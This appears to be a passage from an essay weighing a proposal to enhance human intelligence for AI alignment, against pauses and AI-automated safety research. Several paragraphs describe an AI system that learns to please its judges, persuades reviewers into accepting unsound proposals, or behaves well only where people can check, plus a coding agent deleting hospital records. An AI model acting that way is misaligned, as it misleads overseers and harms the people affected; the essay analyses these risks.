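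If intelligence and forecasting skill had a correlation of 0.2, someone 5 standard deviations above average in intelligence would on average be

0.2 × 5 = 1 standard deviation

above average at forecasting. That would make them a good forecaster but far from an infallible one. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and nobody knows whether the relationship would stay the same so far beyond the range that researchers have tested.

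Intelligence seems to give very little protection against one-sided reasoning, in which people judge evidence and arguments in a way that favours what they already believe. Perkins, Farady and Bushey (1991), in *Everyday Reasoning and the Roots of Intelligence*, asked people for arguments on public questions, such as whether more money would improve schools. People with higher IQs gave more arguments for their own side but hardly any more for the other side.

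*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) describes an experiment on the same weakness. American students read about a German car that was far more likely than a typical family car to kill people in other vehicles, and 78% thought the United States should ban it. When other students read that an American car was equally dangerous, only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students with higher scores on a university entrance test were about as biased as the rest.

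The participants were students answering questions that didn't matter much to them, so the result may not carry over to researchers who have trained themselves to doubt their own work. Intelligent people are also good at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and a team of rivals might catch what each member misses. But in earlier experiments, short courses reduced confirmation bias without making anyone more intelligent, which suggests that intelligence and resistance to confirmation bias are largely separate.

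Benson-Tilsen partly concedes this. The *FAQ* says that wisdom, sanity and philosophical insight are probably even harder to increase than intelligence, so they may have to arise by chance among the people enhanced. If these qualities are unrelated to IQ and only one person in 100 has enough of them, a programme that produced 10,000 brilliant people would yield about 100 suitable researchers, and one that produced 200 would yield about two.

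The claim about self-correction is therefore the weakest part of the argument about ability. People smarter than Einstein might be as careful as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, but existing evidence gives little reason to expect intelligence alone to make them so.

### Could other people trust them?

Yudkowsky and Soares describe people as "pre-aligned" in a way that AI isn't. An enhanced person would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else, and the most intelligent people alive seem to have ordinary motives. The enhancement would also be small compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence, so it shouldn't produce an alien mind.

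They accept that people may reasonably worry about a power grab, but they expect the danger to be manageable if the people chosen are visibly altruistic from the start, gain intelligence slowly, and work in a well-designed institution. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that people have some chance of telling who is kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

These safeguards suit adults much better than embryos, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up to be altruistic. If the enhancement is genetic and happens before birth, an institution can judge people only once they have grown up, and anyone it rejects will still have the enhanced intelligence and be free to work elsewhere.

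Ordinary human motives are also only partly reassuring, because they include the desire for money, status and victory over rivals. Many very intelligent people with ordinary motives already build the AI systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, where HIA stands for human intelligence amplification, Benson-Tilsen collects every reason they could find that enhancement might make AI more dangerous, including some they don't believe. Benson-Tilsen rejects enhancing only morally good people as largely infeasible and ethically fraught. If enhancement is open to everyone, some recipients will go into AI development, which offers high pay, prestige, and puzzles that appeal to clever people.

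Enhancement could speed up both AI development and safety research. Suppose that at the present pace dangerous AI is 40 years away and a way to make it safe is 60 years away. If enhanced people double the speed of both kinds of research, the times fall to 20 and 30 years, and dangerous AI still arrives first. Enhancement helps only if it speeds up safety research more than AI development, or if society prevents the enhanced people from building dangerous AI.

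Readers of *New cause area*, a forum post in which Benson-Tilsen asks for more support for enhancement, raised wider concerns about power. One argued that elected governments or dictators, not the inventors, will decide how the technology is used. The same reader expected people in a country that adopted enhancement to look down on neighbours who had banned it, as groups who believed themselves genetically superior have done before. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much, and overlap so much with other children, that no clear line would divide the two groups. Benson-Tilsen also wants a liberal democracy to develop the technology first and make it cheap and widely available.

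Wide access to enhancement would make a small ruling class of enhanced people less likely, but it would also make it harder to keep enhanced people out of AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan for a carefully chosen team would make that easier, but at a greater risk of creating such a class.

Another reader suggested offering free enhancement only to people who also accepted a "moral upgrade", such as greater compassion, but admitted that it isn't obvious who would define moral improvement. No such upgrade exists, and a government that could change its citizens' morals might be more frightening than a few selfish people with enhanced intelligence.

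### Would there be enough time?

Yudkowsky and Soares say governments would have to shut down advanced AI development to create enough time for enhancement to help. In their words, enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development". They doubt that people could solve the alignment problem in the middle of an arms race, even if AI tools helped biologists raise those people's intelligence well beyond Einstein's. They want a large number of enhanced researchers to have many years, perhaps decades, to work on it.

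The researchers would first have to grow up. On the optimistic timetable in the last section, the first people with heavily edited genomes would turn 20 in 2056. If they then needed 20 years to solve the problem, a halt that began now would have to last about 50 years. An effective way to enhance adults could make the halt much shorter, but nobody has one.

The slowdowns that AI companies have accepted so far are much shorter. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Fifty years is more than 400 times as long as six weeks.

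The pause may also have delayed AI progress by less than six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland reports a model in which the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though this is probably slightly too low. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had merely reached a natural gap between training runs. Another thought that employees would expose a fake pause, and that the public statement was valuable anyway.

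Amodei never meant the delay as a step towards a halt lasting many years. The announcement describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Amodei instead proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

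Lifland wants a much longer slowdown and thinks it would need an agreement with China, because the American lead is far shorter than the time required. Even an agreement might not be enough for a 50-year plan. Benson-Tilsen observes that governments can detect and regulate huge data centres, but people can do theoretical research on ordinary computers. Ideas for building AI would keep accumulating during a long halt, so somebody might need less and less computing power to break it, and enhanced people might be especially good at producing such ideas.

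Yudkowsky and Soares think the halt is necessary whether or not anyone pursues enhancement, and they invite people who dislike the enhancement plan to support the halt anyway. Their position is consistent, but it makes enhancement a suggestion for how to use a halt, which offers little to people who believe a halt won't happen. The best reply is that more intelligent people could help to bring about or maintain one. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* suggests that they might design better treaties, or advance medicine and science so quickly that people would see less need to rush towards superintelligence. But these people would also take decades to arrive, so it is much more plausible that they could extend a halt than start one.

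### Could AI do the research instead?

The main alternative is to have AI systems do much of the safety research. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that the work may be enormous and may have to happen very fast, while people are slow and scarce. An AI system doesn't need 20 years to grow up, and a company can run thousands of copies of it. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes one version of the plan, in which developers first build AI agents as trustworthy and competent as the best people alive, then ask them to solve the remaining problems.

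Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI system able to solve a problem that the best human researchers cannot would already be intelligent enough to be dangerous. They also say that people would have no way to check whether its proposals were safe. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) adds that AI will be able to help make AI more capable long before it can help align it, so the danger may grow faster than researchers' ability to reduce it.

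The checking problem begins during training. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to* explains the worry that people who can't do the research themselves will reward answers that match their existing opinions, and so teach the AI to repeat their mistakes. Judging research may still be too hard for them, even though it is easier than producing it. For example, when Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano debated in 2021 how suddenly AI would advance, many well-informed people couldn't tell which of them was right.

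An AI system that learned to please its judges could make the result of the earlier calculation much worse. If its unsound proposals were so persuasive that the team accepted 20% of them instead of 5%, the chance that an accepted proposal was sound would fall from 15% to about 4%.

Carlsmith replies that a lot of alignment research resembles biology, physics or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results and experiments help correct their mistakes. Their record is worse in philosophy and in predictions about the distant future. Another possible answer is to train AI on many questions with known answers and hope that it will also find and report the truth on questions whose answers nobody knows. The central disagreement is whether it would, and a deceptive AI system could behave well only on the questions people can check.

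Some safety research is probably easier to check than the rest. People can test whether a new monitoring method catches planted bad behaviour, but they can't run the same kind of test on a theory of how a superintelligence will behave once nobody can stop it. AI could therefore do a lot of useful safety work even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the hardest part.

Their objection also applies to their own plan, though less strongly. If enhanced researchers announced that they had solved the alignment problem, ordinary scientists and politicians might not be able to check the solution either. They would have to rely on the researchers' honesty, and perhaps on a second enhanced team that reached the same conclusion independently. People have long experience judging one another's character and can usually follow one another's reasoning. That makes enhanced people easier to trust than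 an unfamiliar AI system, but their work might not be much easier to check.

### Does the argument support enhancing today's reviewers?

These arguments give little support for giving a code reviewer modafinil. Yudkowsky and Soares want extraordinary people to solve a research problem that nobody has solved. A reviewer has a long queue of outputs, most of which an ordinary expert could judge with enough time. The reviewer's mistakes come largely from haste, fatigue, missing knowledge and too much trust in the AI, and fixing most of them wouldn't require extraordinary intelligence.

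Drugs and training also produce gains far too small for Yudkowsky and Soares's purpose. Their plan starts by shutting down the companies that build the most advanced AI, which would leave many of today's reviewers with much less to review.

The case for helping reviewers doesn't depend on any of the four premises. A reviewer who stops a coding agent from deleting a hospital's records prevents harm, whether or not anyone learns how to make a superintelligence safe.
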